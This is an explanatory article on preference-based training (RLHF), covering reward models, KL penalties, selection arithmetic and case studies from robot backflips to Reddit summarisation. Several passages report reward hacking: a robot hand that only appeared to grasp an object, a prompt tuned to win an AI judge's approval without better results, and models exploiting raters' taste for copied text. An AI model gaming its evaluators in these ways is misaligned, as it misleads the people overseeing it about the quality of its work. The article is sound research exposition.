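# The ratchet effect in preference-based training: how raters improve a model beyond what they could produce themselves

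## How choosing between outputs can improve a model

Preference-based training improves an AI model by showing its outputs to raters, recording which ones they prefer, and changing the model so that it produces more outputs like those. The raters may be people or other models. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it after a model has learned to predict text, and it plays a large part in turning that model into an assistant. It also works for simulated robots, game-playing programs and image generators.

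Raters do not have to be able to do the task themselves. Someone who could not write a decent sonnet can often tell which of two sonnets is better, and a model trained on enough such choices may come to write better sonnets than any of the raters could. If developers repeat the process with the improved model, collecting new choices between new outputs, the improvements can accumulate. This is the ratchet effect, named after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The name is not an established technical term. Researchers mostly write that evaluation is easier than generation, or refer to a generation-verification gap, the amount by which judging an output is easier than producing a good one. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert counts the relative ease of judging among the core intuitions for why preference data works so well, and applies it to AI raters as well as human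 ones.

Unlike preference-based training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of the wanted output produced by a person or a stronger model. SFT adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of each demonstration. A model that did this perfectly would write just as its demonstrators do, including their mistakes. It might beat a careless demonstrator by averaging out individual errors, but the training objective doesn't reward this. For some tasks, nobody can supply a demonstration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which a person can watch and judge but cannot easily steer.

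### The training loop

The best-known form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit the 2017 work with popularising today's standard method. They describe a repeated process in which developers collect feedback on the model's outputs, fit a second model to that feedback, and train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

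Each round starts with two answers sampled from the model in training, both to the same prompt. Researchers call this model the policy and write it as π, where π(y | x) is the probability that it answers the prompt x with the output y. The two answers can differ because a language model picks each word partly at random, and both go to a rater.

The rater says which output is better. Christiano and colleagues had raters compare clips of one to two seconds. Raters could also mark a pair as equal or as impossible to compare, and pairs marked impossible to compare were discarded. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people found comparisons easier in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only the better of the alternatives on offer. Both may be wrong, and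 the model can still learn from the pair.

People are far too slow to judge every output that reinforcement learning needs, which can run to thousands of hours of a simulated robot's experience. So the developers train a reward model: a model that takes an output and returns a score r, fitted so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

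P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points is used to estimate the chance that one player beats the other.

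Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

The sum Σ runs over all the comparisons collected, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model puts output A one point ahead of B. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. A confident wrong prediction adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one, so a few careless raters could distort the fit badly. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that a human answers at random 10% of the time, which in effect keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

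Then comes the change to the policy itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over prompts x and over outputs y that the current policy π produces. The reference model, π₀, is usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π concentrates on outputs that π₀ rarely produced. The number β sets the weight of the KL term, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from the raters' choices among fairly ordinary outputs, and its scores are less trustworthy for strange ones.

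With the policy updated, the developers sample again, and the loop begins anew.

A simpler way to use a score is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a known limit on how far this can move the distribution of outputs. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is 0.19 for two draws and 0.64 for four, so keeping the best of a few samples changes the distribution only mildly. Best-of-n doesn't change the model itself, but if developers then train the model to imitate the winning outputs, they have completed a round of preference-based training.

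### What one round gains

How much better should a model get from one round? An idealised case gives a formula. Suppose that the outputs for a given prompt have a true quality q, a single number, and that q follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) whose standard deviation, or spread, is σ. Raters do not see q. They form a judged score s, which is also normal and has correlation ρ with q across the outputs the model currently produces. They keep the best of n by their own judgement, and training then makes the model's typical output as good as the ones they kept. Under these assumptions

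gain in true quality = i × ρ × σ

where i is the selection strength: how far the highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies above the average, measured in spreads.

The output with the highest judged score s is, on average, i standard deviations above the mean on s. If s and quality q are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an output one standard deviation above the mean on s is, on average, ρ standard deviations above the mean on q. The chosen output is therefore, on average, iρ standard deviations above the mean on q, and multiplying by the standard deviation of q gives the formula in units of quality.

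The value of i for two draws is 0.56. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats the quality of sampled responses as normally distributed, which makes the average gap between two draws 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ (π here is the circle constant). The better draw is on average half that gap above the mean. For four draws i is 1.03, and for sixteen it is 1.77, figures that Hu and Tang (2026) use in their analysis of selection in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Quadrupling the number of draws from four to sixteen therefore increases the gain by about 72%.

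The correlation ρ is an abstract quantity, but it translates into something one can measure, the share of pairs in which the rater picks the truly better output:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This comes from Greiner's relation, a 1909 formula that *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) restates. It relates the ordinary correlation ρ between two normally distributed quantities to Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Raters who are right 75% of the time have ρ = 0.71, and a best-of-2 round with them gains 0.40σ. Raters who are right 60% of the time have ρ = 0.31 and gain 0.17σ. At 50% the choices are random and the gain is zero, and below 50% the gain is negative.

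Mediocre raters are therefore still useful. If the 60% raters can score sixteen outputs as reliably as they score two, their best-of-16 round gains 0.55σ, about the same as a best-of-2 round with perfect raters. The formula has no term for how well the raters could do the task themselves, and their skill affects the gain only through ρ. This makes the ratchet possible, because a rule for scoring outputs can be simpler to learn than a rule for producing them.

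Plant and animal breeders have used the same arithmetic for decades. Lorenz (2013), in *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection*, gives the breeder's equation as R = i × r × σ, where R is the response to one generation of selection, i is the selection intensity, r is the correlation between true and estimated breeding value, and σ is the spread of breeding values. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* lists the ways to increase R, and most have an obvious counterpart in training. Developers can ask several raters about each pair, much as breeders replicate field trials to measure each plant more accurately, and they can draw more samples to have more candidates to select from. Breeders also shorten the time between generations. The analogy is weakest on inheritance, because seeds reliably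 carry the parents' genes, but a change in parameters may not make the winning outputs' strengths more common across prompts that no rater has looked at.

In theory, the formula also applies to RLHF with a KL penalty. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. If the scores are normally distributed, this raises true quality by the same i × ρ × σ, where i is the spread of the scores divided by β. Setting β equal to that spread gives i = 1, about the same as one best-of-4 round. A smaller β makes selection stronger. Actual training never finds the exact optimum, so the formula is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

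### When raters also reward something else

So far the raters' mistakes have been noise, and noise only slows progress. Real raters also have tastes in common. Lambert lists several that are known to get into preference data: a liking for long answers, for certain formatting, for a good opening, and for answers that agree with or flatter the reader. Let b stand for any such persuasive feature, and suppose the judged score is s = q + b. The same reasoning gives the gain in each part. True quality rises by i times the covariance of q with s, divided by the spread of s, and b rises by i times the covariance of b with s, divided by the same spread. (Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two spreads.)

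If quality has a spread of 1 and b, the persuasiveness that raters also reward, has a spread of 0.5 and is unrelated to quality, then the variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and its spread is 1.12. A best-of-4 round adds 1.03 × 1 / 1.12 = 0.92 to quality and 1.03 × 0.25 / 1.12 = 0.23 to b. Rewarding persuasion does some harm at this stage, but most of the increase in score comes from better quality.

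Now suppose that the spread of quality later shrinks to 0.3 while b varies as much as before. This is plausible wherever quality has a ceiling. For example, a correct answer to a sum can still become longer or more flattering, but not more correct. A round now adds 0.16 to quality and 0.44 to b.

Finally, suppose that answers with more b start to have lower quality, with a covariance of −0.12 between the two. This may happen when answers are limited in length and every sentence of reassurance replaces a sentence of substance. Quality now falls by 0.10 in each round, even though the judged score still rises.

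| Current outputs | Pairs judged correctly | Change in quality | Change in b | Change in judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality spread 1, b unrelated | 85% | +0.92 | +0.23 | +1.15 |
| Quality spread 0.3, b unrelated | 67% | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.60 |
| Quality spread 0.3, covariance −0.12 | 40% | −0.10 | +0.42 | +0.33 |

The raters apply the same rule, q + b, in all three rows. Their accuracy drops from 85% to 40% because the outputs have changed. Rater accuracy measured on an early model's outputs can therefore be a poor guide to how accurately the same raters will judge a later model's outputs. Someone who watched only the judged score would see progress slow, as expected, and would have no sign that quality had started to fall. Researchers call this decline in quality over-optimisation when the judged score comes from a reward model.

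Breeders call the movement in b a correlated response, in which a trait changes because selection acts on another trait correlated with it. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* predicts such responses by multiplying the direct response by the genetic correlation between the two traits.

Casper and colleagues describe researchers who used human judgements of flat images to try to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the viewer and the object, because raters could not tell this from moving towards the object. Wahi reports that in a production system, an automated change to a prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did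 not change. The gain was entirely in b, though it came from a change to the prompt rather than to the model's parameters.

An imperfect score need not eventually do harm. Wahi's counterexample is a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks the outputs perfectly, so selecting on it cannot lower quality. Similarly, a taste that raters share matters only to the extent that outputs differ in the feature the raters favor. Repeatedly choosing on q + b does lower the correlation between q and b, since an output can survive by being high on either one, but in the normal model this alone can never make selection lower quality. Quality can fall only if the model's outputs also trade quality for persuasiveness in some other way, as in the limited-length example above.

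### What repeated rounds require

The outputs have to differ in quality, because the gain, i × ρ × σ, is zero when σ is zero. Selection also reduces this variety. Suppose training reproduced the winners of a best-of-4 round perfectly and introduced nothing new. A second best-of-4 round would then be equivalent to a best-of-16 draw from the original model, and would add 0.74, compared with 1.03 for the first round (in units of ρσ). Ten such rounds are equivalent to picking the best of about a million outputs, far more than people could read for each prompt. But even the best of a million normal draws is only a little under five standard deviations above the mean. To improve further, the model has to produce outputs that were practically absent before. Wahi notes that changes to parameters can make a behaviour common even if it was too rare under the starting model to appear in any feasible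 number of samples.

Raters also have to be right more often than wrong about the model's current outputs. Asking more raters helps if their errors are independent, as when people get tired or click the wrong button. It does not reduce b, the bias that raters share. If a hundred raters all like confident prose, they will agree with one another and make the same mistakes.

For a model to keep improving, the gains from one round must carry over to the next, which depends partly on the choice of reference model. If every round uses the original model as the reference π₀, with the same β and the same reward model, then every round has the same best policy, and further rounds add nothing once training has found it. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the shifts add up, and the model moves further from the original.

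Some of the apparent gain may also not be real. Hu and Tang studied loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, since a rewrite can score better partly by luck. With 16 test items, which the loop used repeatedly, the final score overstated accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 points; with 256 items, it did so by 1 to 5 points. In their model, true quality can even fall while every accepted change appears to be a gain, if the proposals are harmful on average and too alike to tell apart. They saw declines in exploratory runs but not in their larger pre-registered study, so the evidence is stronger for overstated progress than for actual decline. Their loops changed instructions rather than parameters,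 and the proposals were mostly worse than what they would replace. In the simpler arithmetic above, where raters choose among a model's ordinary outputs, pure noise wastes effort but does not reduce quality.

A reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because it has to score outputs unlike those it was trained on. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) assumes in its definitions that the learned reward is close to the true one only on samples from the reference model. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved results and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Lambert reports that developers generally want comparisons of outputs from the current model or a close relative, but says the need for this is not well documented.

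Fresh comparisons can correct errors in the reward model but not errors in the raters' own judgement. In the last row of the table, the raters themselves are scoring q + b, so new judgements would be just as wrong as old ones. Collecting them more often would only make the reward model copy the raters' mistake more accurately. Fixing this would require changing what raters can see or how they judge.

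All of these numbers depend on simplifying assumptions. Quality need not follow a bell curve, and updating a neural network's parameters does not simply copy the winning outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality* raises the point that if comparisons are the only access to what people value, there may be no true numerical reward behind them, just an ordering. The terms of the formula are also hard to measure from outside. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so outsiders can only guess at ρ and σ for most systems. The direction of the change is easier to predict than its size. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a round of selection raises average quality if the outputs that raters choose are better on average than the outputs they had to choose from, and if training preserves that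 difference.

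## The backflip: a movement raters could recognise but not demonstrate

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. A program controls it by choosing three numbers, one per joint, many times a second. A person would find it very hard to produce a backflip by picking those numbers, but almost anyone can see whether the robot has done one. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained the Hopper to do backflips using about 900 choices between pairs of short clips. One of their stated aims was a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it.

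### Earlier work

Researchers had been training programs on human judgements for about a decade. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) describes one popular method, TAMER, in which a person watches the program act and scores how good or bad its current action is. In interactive evolution, a person picks favourites from a set of computer-generated designs and the program breeds the next set from them. Picbreeder, a 2008 website, let visitors evolve pictures this way, and a 2016 project bred behaviours for Super Mario. Interactive evolution is the simplest form of the ratchet, but without a learned model of the person's taste, someone has to look at every candidate.

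The 2017 method, like *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), learns a reward function from comparisons and then optimises it. The earlier tasks were small, with at most four degrees of freedom, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced these features with neural networks and moved to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They also showed raters short clips instead of whole attempts, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human effort.

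### How the experiment ran

The training loop was the one described above, including the assumption that 10% of the rater's answers were random, but its three steps ran at the same time. The policy kept training in the simulator while the rater compared clips and a separate process refitted the reward model to the answers so far.

The reward model was an average of several networks, usually three, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. To choose each pair to show a rater, the researchers drew about ten candidate pairs and picked the one on which the networks' predictions of the rater's answer differed most. The method was crude, and on some tasks random pairs worked better.

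In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy that had not yet been trained. The first choices in the backflip experiment were therefore between clips of flailing. The rater only had to say which clip was closer to a backflip, so they might choose one in which the robot happened to tip backwards. As the policy improved, the rater could choose between better attempts.

### The backflip

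The researchers rated the backflip clips themselves in under an hour, and the Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of footage, so the researchers saw only about 1% of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest.

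The same procedure produced two other behaviours. A simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In the Atari racing game Enduro, 1,300 comparisons taught a policy to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this.

A programmer can specify a backflip in code. OpenAI published a reward function for one, which multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a term that grows with height and a few other quantities. Writing it took two hours, and OpenAI considered the resulting flip much less elegant than the one learned from human choices. The comparisons therefore saved time and gave a better-looking result, but the people who built the method also rated the clips and judged the elegance.

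An outside test by Gandhi and colleagues gave a more modest result. They ran the 2017 method on the same robot with 350 comparisons and got one backflip in eight seconds, while reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward produced two. The method seems to work for other researchers, although it may need more than 350 comparisons to work well.

### Tasks with a known score

Christiano and colleagues also used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the policy and used to measure its performance. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then spent 3 to 5 seconds on each comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours. For Atari games, the instructions were to play for five minutes before rating.

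On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the rater with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward. This is probably because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes the task easier to learn.

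Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than synthetic ones, but in two cases human judgement had an advantage. Contractors rating the four-legged Ant robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their ratings guided learning better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright. In the ordinary version of Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their ratings beat a standard learning algorithm that used the game's own score. That algorithm rarely passed cars by chance, so it had little to learn from.

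With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies learned a good deal on most of the seven Atari games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

### Why comparisons and not scores

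Comparisons were easier for people to give consistently, but they also had an advantage that did not depend on human error. When the researchers trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact true reward, it worked much worse on the robotics tasks than training it on comparisons. The rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires predicting which clip has the higher reward. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

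Scores can work well when raters have a reference to compare against. Gandhi and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how similar a clip of the robot was to a clip from a video of a backflip. Their robot did two backflips with 350 ratings, and one with the same number of comparisons. The test does not isolate the effect of scoring, since their method could also learn from the video. They also got the robot to do a backflip using a YouTube video of a person. A person can demonstrate a backflip with their own body, but the video does not contain the joint commands that a one-legged robot needs, so training still required human ratings.

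Clip length also mattered. Raters needed a moment to understand any scene, so very short clips wasted their time. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length at which raters spent most of their time watching and judging.

### What happens when the feedback stops

To test whether fresh comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and performance was poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned how to avoid losing points but not how to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

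Bad judgement did not cause the failure, because the comparisons in this test were synthetic and every answer was correct according to the true reward. The reward model had learned only part of what matters in Pong from early clips, and the policy became very good at that part. If raters had seen the endless rallies, they could have compared them with clips in which the policy won a point.

### What the raters could not see

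The raters may have been the problem in Qbert, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them. The policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, but a policy trained on synthetic comparisons eventually performed nearly as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate.

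The robot hand mentioned earlier, which only appeared to grasp an object, comes from OpenAI's account of the same project. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

Some qualities do not show up in a video. The official rewards for the robotics tasks penalised large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters cannot see torque, so the researchers removed the penalty, which made the test fair. But excessive force can wear out or break a physical robot, and a rater watching clips might never notice it.

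### From one flip to two

For the robots, the 2017 reward model scored each instant separately and added up the scores. Such a model cannot count rotations, because an instant in the second flip can look exactly like one in the first. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) introduced a reward model that takes in the preceding sequence of movements and gives some moments more weight than others. With this model and 300 comparisons, collected in three rounds of 100, the Hopper learned to do two backflips in a single jump. It failed to learn this with a reward model that scored instants separately.

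That is a third of the comparisons used in 2017, for a harder movement. But the researchers changed more than the reward model. The policy first explored without human feedback, and after each round the researchers rescored its old experience with the updated reward model and reused it. As in 2017, the raters were the researchers themselves.

### Real robots

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) used the method to train a drone to fly continuous vertical loops from 1,000 human comparisons. Rating and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The team trained the policy in simulation, and it then flew a real 220-gram drone without further training. They also taught the drone to fly a vertical figure of eight, for which they had no hand-written reward.

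The loop did have a reward formula, written by the rater. Excluding ties, the rater's choices agreed with it only 60.7% of the time. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula missed qualities such as smoothness and timing. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, since there was only one rater and the clips were short. But the rater clearly did not choose by the formula, and the policy trained on their choices flew the loop. Video still limited what raters could judge, because they could see the drone's path but not its energy use, and their view depended on the camera angle.

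Comparisons still take human time, and *DAPPER* (2025) describes the number needed as the main obstacle to teaching four-legged robots to walk this way. A language model can do the rating instead. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave a language model numerical records of a robot's movement, such as its height, its tilt and which feet touched the ground, and asked which of two attempts was better. A four-legged robot trained with this feedback learned a backflip, which hand-written rewards alone had not achieved. The training also used a hand-written reward, so the language model's choices were only partly responsible for the result.

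Other teams start from demonstrations and use human judgement to improve on them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, had people steer a robot arm through 50 to 200 peeling strokes, trained a policy to imitate them, and then refined it with one expert's scores for the quality of the peel. Success on apples rose from three of five trials to all five, and on potatoes from four to all five. These are very small samples. The refinement gave more weight to the best-scored moments in the demonstrations, so it had little scope to go beyond what the operators had done.

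In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a robot outperformed its demonstrations in simulation. It had to put a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. Raters judged speed and choice of peg separately, and the policy learned to combine them, placing the nut on the right peg faster than any demonstration had.

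Separate judgements also helped on real robots, where a single overall choice can be hard to make. If one robot moves a slice of toast with its fingers and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, it is unclear which did better. Torne and colleagues let raters name the qualities they wanted to compare, and across four real tasks the resulting policies beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. The qualities changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, the rater first judged whether it made each fold. Once the robot folded reliably, this no longer separated good attempts from bad ones, so the rater judged wrinkles and alignment instead.

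## Summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones

Almost anyone can demonstrate summarising, unlike the Hopper's backflip, so the task allows a direct comparison between a model that imitates people and one trained on their preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made that comparison in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Raters came to prefer the preference-trained model's summaries to the posters' own.

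### How the experiment ran

The researchers filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). More than half of the posts were about relationships. The researchers defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can't read it.

Supervised fine-tuning on the posters' summaries produced the starting policy. Raters then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, drawn from current and earlier policies and from the posters. Training followed the usual RLHF loop with a KL penalty. The team collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches, each time retraining the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far.

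When a preference-trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters summarized posts, raters preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, the rate was 43%. A perfect imitator would be preferred about half the time, so making the imitator even larger would probably not have raised its rate to 61%. A preference-trained policy with 6.7 billion parameters reached roughly 70%.

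Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from an imitator of the same size. The biggest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary included. Although the policy had trained only on Reddit, its summaries of news articles were almost as good as those of a same-sized model trained on news summaries, and about half as long.

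### What the comparison leaves open

Part of the gain came from length. The policy learned to use most of the 48 tokens it was allowed, and a longer summary can cover more. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which policy wrote each summary and how long the summaries were, then used it to estimate how often each policy would win if the lengths were equal. The larger policy's win rate fell to about 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over the imitator. Using the available space is reasonable, but developers could probably have got some of this benefit just by making the imitator write more.

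The human summaries were also fairly easy to beat. The experiment shows that the policy beat the demonstrations it had learned from, but since the raters did not write those summaries, it doesn't show that the policy could beat a summary by one of its own raters.

Stiennon and colleagues found that human-written reference summaries of news articles can be weak. Their raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. Suspecting a mistake, the researchers read 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them, the rater had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on the seven-point scale. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters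 had judged reasonably.

The two methods also differed in cost. The comparisons took thousands of hours of rater time, while the posters' summaries were free. A fair test would have spent the same hours on carefully written demonstrations and trained an imitator on those, but the team considered this too expensive and did not run it. The gap between 61% and 43% therefore combines the advantage of preferences over imitation with the advantage of paying for a large amount of careful human work, and better demonstrations might have closed much of it.

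### The raters who rewarded copying

An earlier project by several of the same researchers shows how much the results depend on the raters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. The training worked well for simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, the model could continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, and raters preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

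Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human choices, each picking the best of four summaries. Raters then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The researchers found these numbers worrying because the model was mostly copying. In its Reddit summaries, 71% of the sentences came whole from the source, and in its news summaries, 98% did. The model had some skill in choosing what to copy, and usually skipped an opening such as "hi" or "hello". But the raters liked copying so much that they also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time.

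The researchers instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, so copying had some value. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found 26 accurate ones from the copying model, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But a rater can check for copying in seconds, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters did this instead of judging the summary. Copying would then be b, the feature that raters reward alongside quality. Raters picked the same summary out of four as the researchers 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement between two researchers and 25% by chance.

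The team continuously added raters' new choices to the training data, so by the time anyone identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

### What better rating changed

For the 2020 project, the team switched to collecting ratings in batches and worked closely with the raters. New raters went through paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, and they sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers by video call. Raters wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, because ambiguities are easy to miss after reading it. The team dismissed the worst raters.

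On pairs of summaries from the smaller imitator, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Raters also no longer favored copying, and crude extracts from Reddit posts did badly with them. The larger preference-trained policy took 46% of its word pairs from the post, slightly less than the 49% of the imitator it started from.

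Better raters were probably only part of the reason, since the 2020 models were also larger and began training from a model that already imitated human summaries. In 2019, that starting point alone had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%. But the 2019 raters preferred the copying model to the one that copied less by 80% to 20%, so further training on their choices would have pushed the model back towards copying.

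Agreement between raters is not the same as accuracy. Suppose two raters each pick the truly better summary with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% then implies that each is right about 84% of the time. That estimate is too high if they share a bias, such as a preference for copied text.

Raters also agreed less often as the summaries improved. Two raters agreed on 71% of pairs from the larger imitator, but on 60% of pairs from the larger preference-trained policy. By the same formula, individual accuracy fell from about 82% to 73%, although the second figure is uncertain because it comes from few comparisons. The reward model's agreement with raters fell too, from 70% to 62%. Agreement would be expected to fall if the policy's summaries had become more alike in quality, because raters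 would have smaller differences to judge.

Random errors did surprisingly little harm. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the raters who agreed least with others and, separately, the answers that raters had marked as uncertain, but neither change improved the reward model. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually paid for only one answer per pair to cover more pairs.

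### When a higher score means a worse summary

The researchers also tested how far they could trust the reward model. They used an earlier version of it to train policies with different KL penalties, so that some stayed close to the imitator and others moved far from it. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the posters'. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters liked the summaries less, though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

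The final policies had a KL divergence from the imitator of 14 to 18. A policy with a divergence of 250 wrote barely literate complaints. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, debt and old scars used many of the same phrases. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

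The raters in 2020 could see this failure, so new comparisons would have corrected the reward model, whereas more comparisons in 2019 would only have rewarded more copying.

Some of the reward model's mistakes were visible before anyone optimised against it. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model gave the shorter version the higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary usually raised its score from the smaller reward model, even for posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The model had probably learned to treat the question as a sign of a good summary because so many of the training posts asked for relationship advice.

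ROUGE, long a standard automatic measure of summary quality, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. When the researchers drew many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model to choose.

### The curve of over-optimisation

Measuring this decline precisely takes far more human judgements than most projects can collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its rankings, optimised a policy against those, and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model's scores defined which output was better, any decline had to come from the smaller reward models' errors in reproducing them.

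Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and reward model, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted results well up to 60,000 draws. The formula for reinforcement learning fits worse near zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

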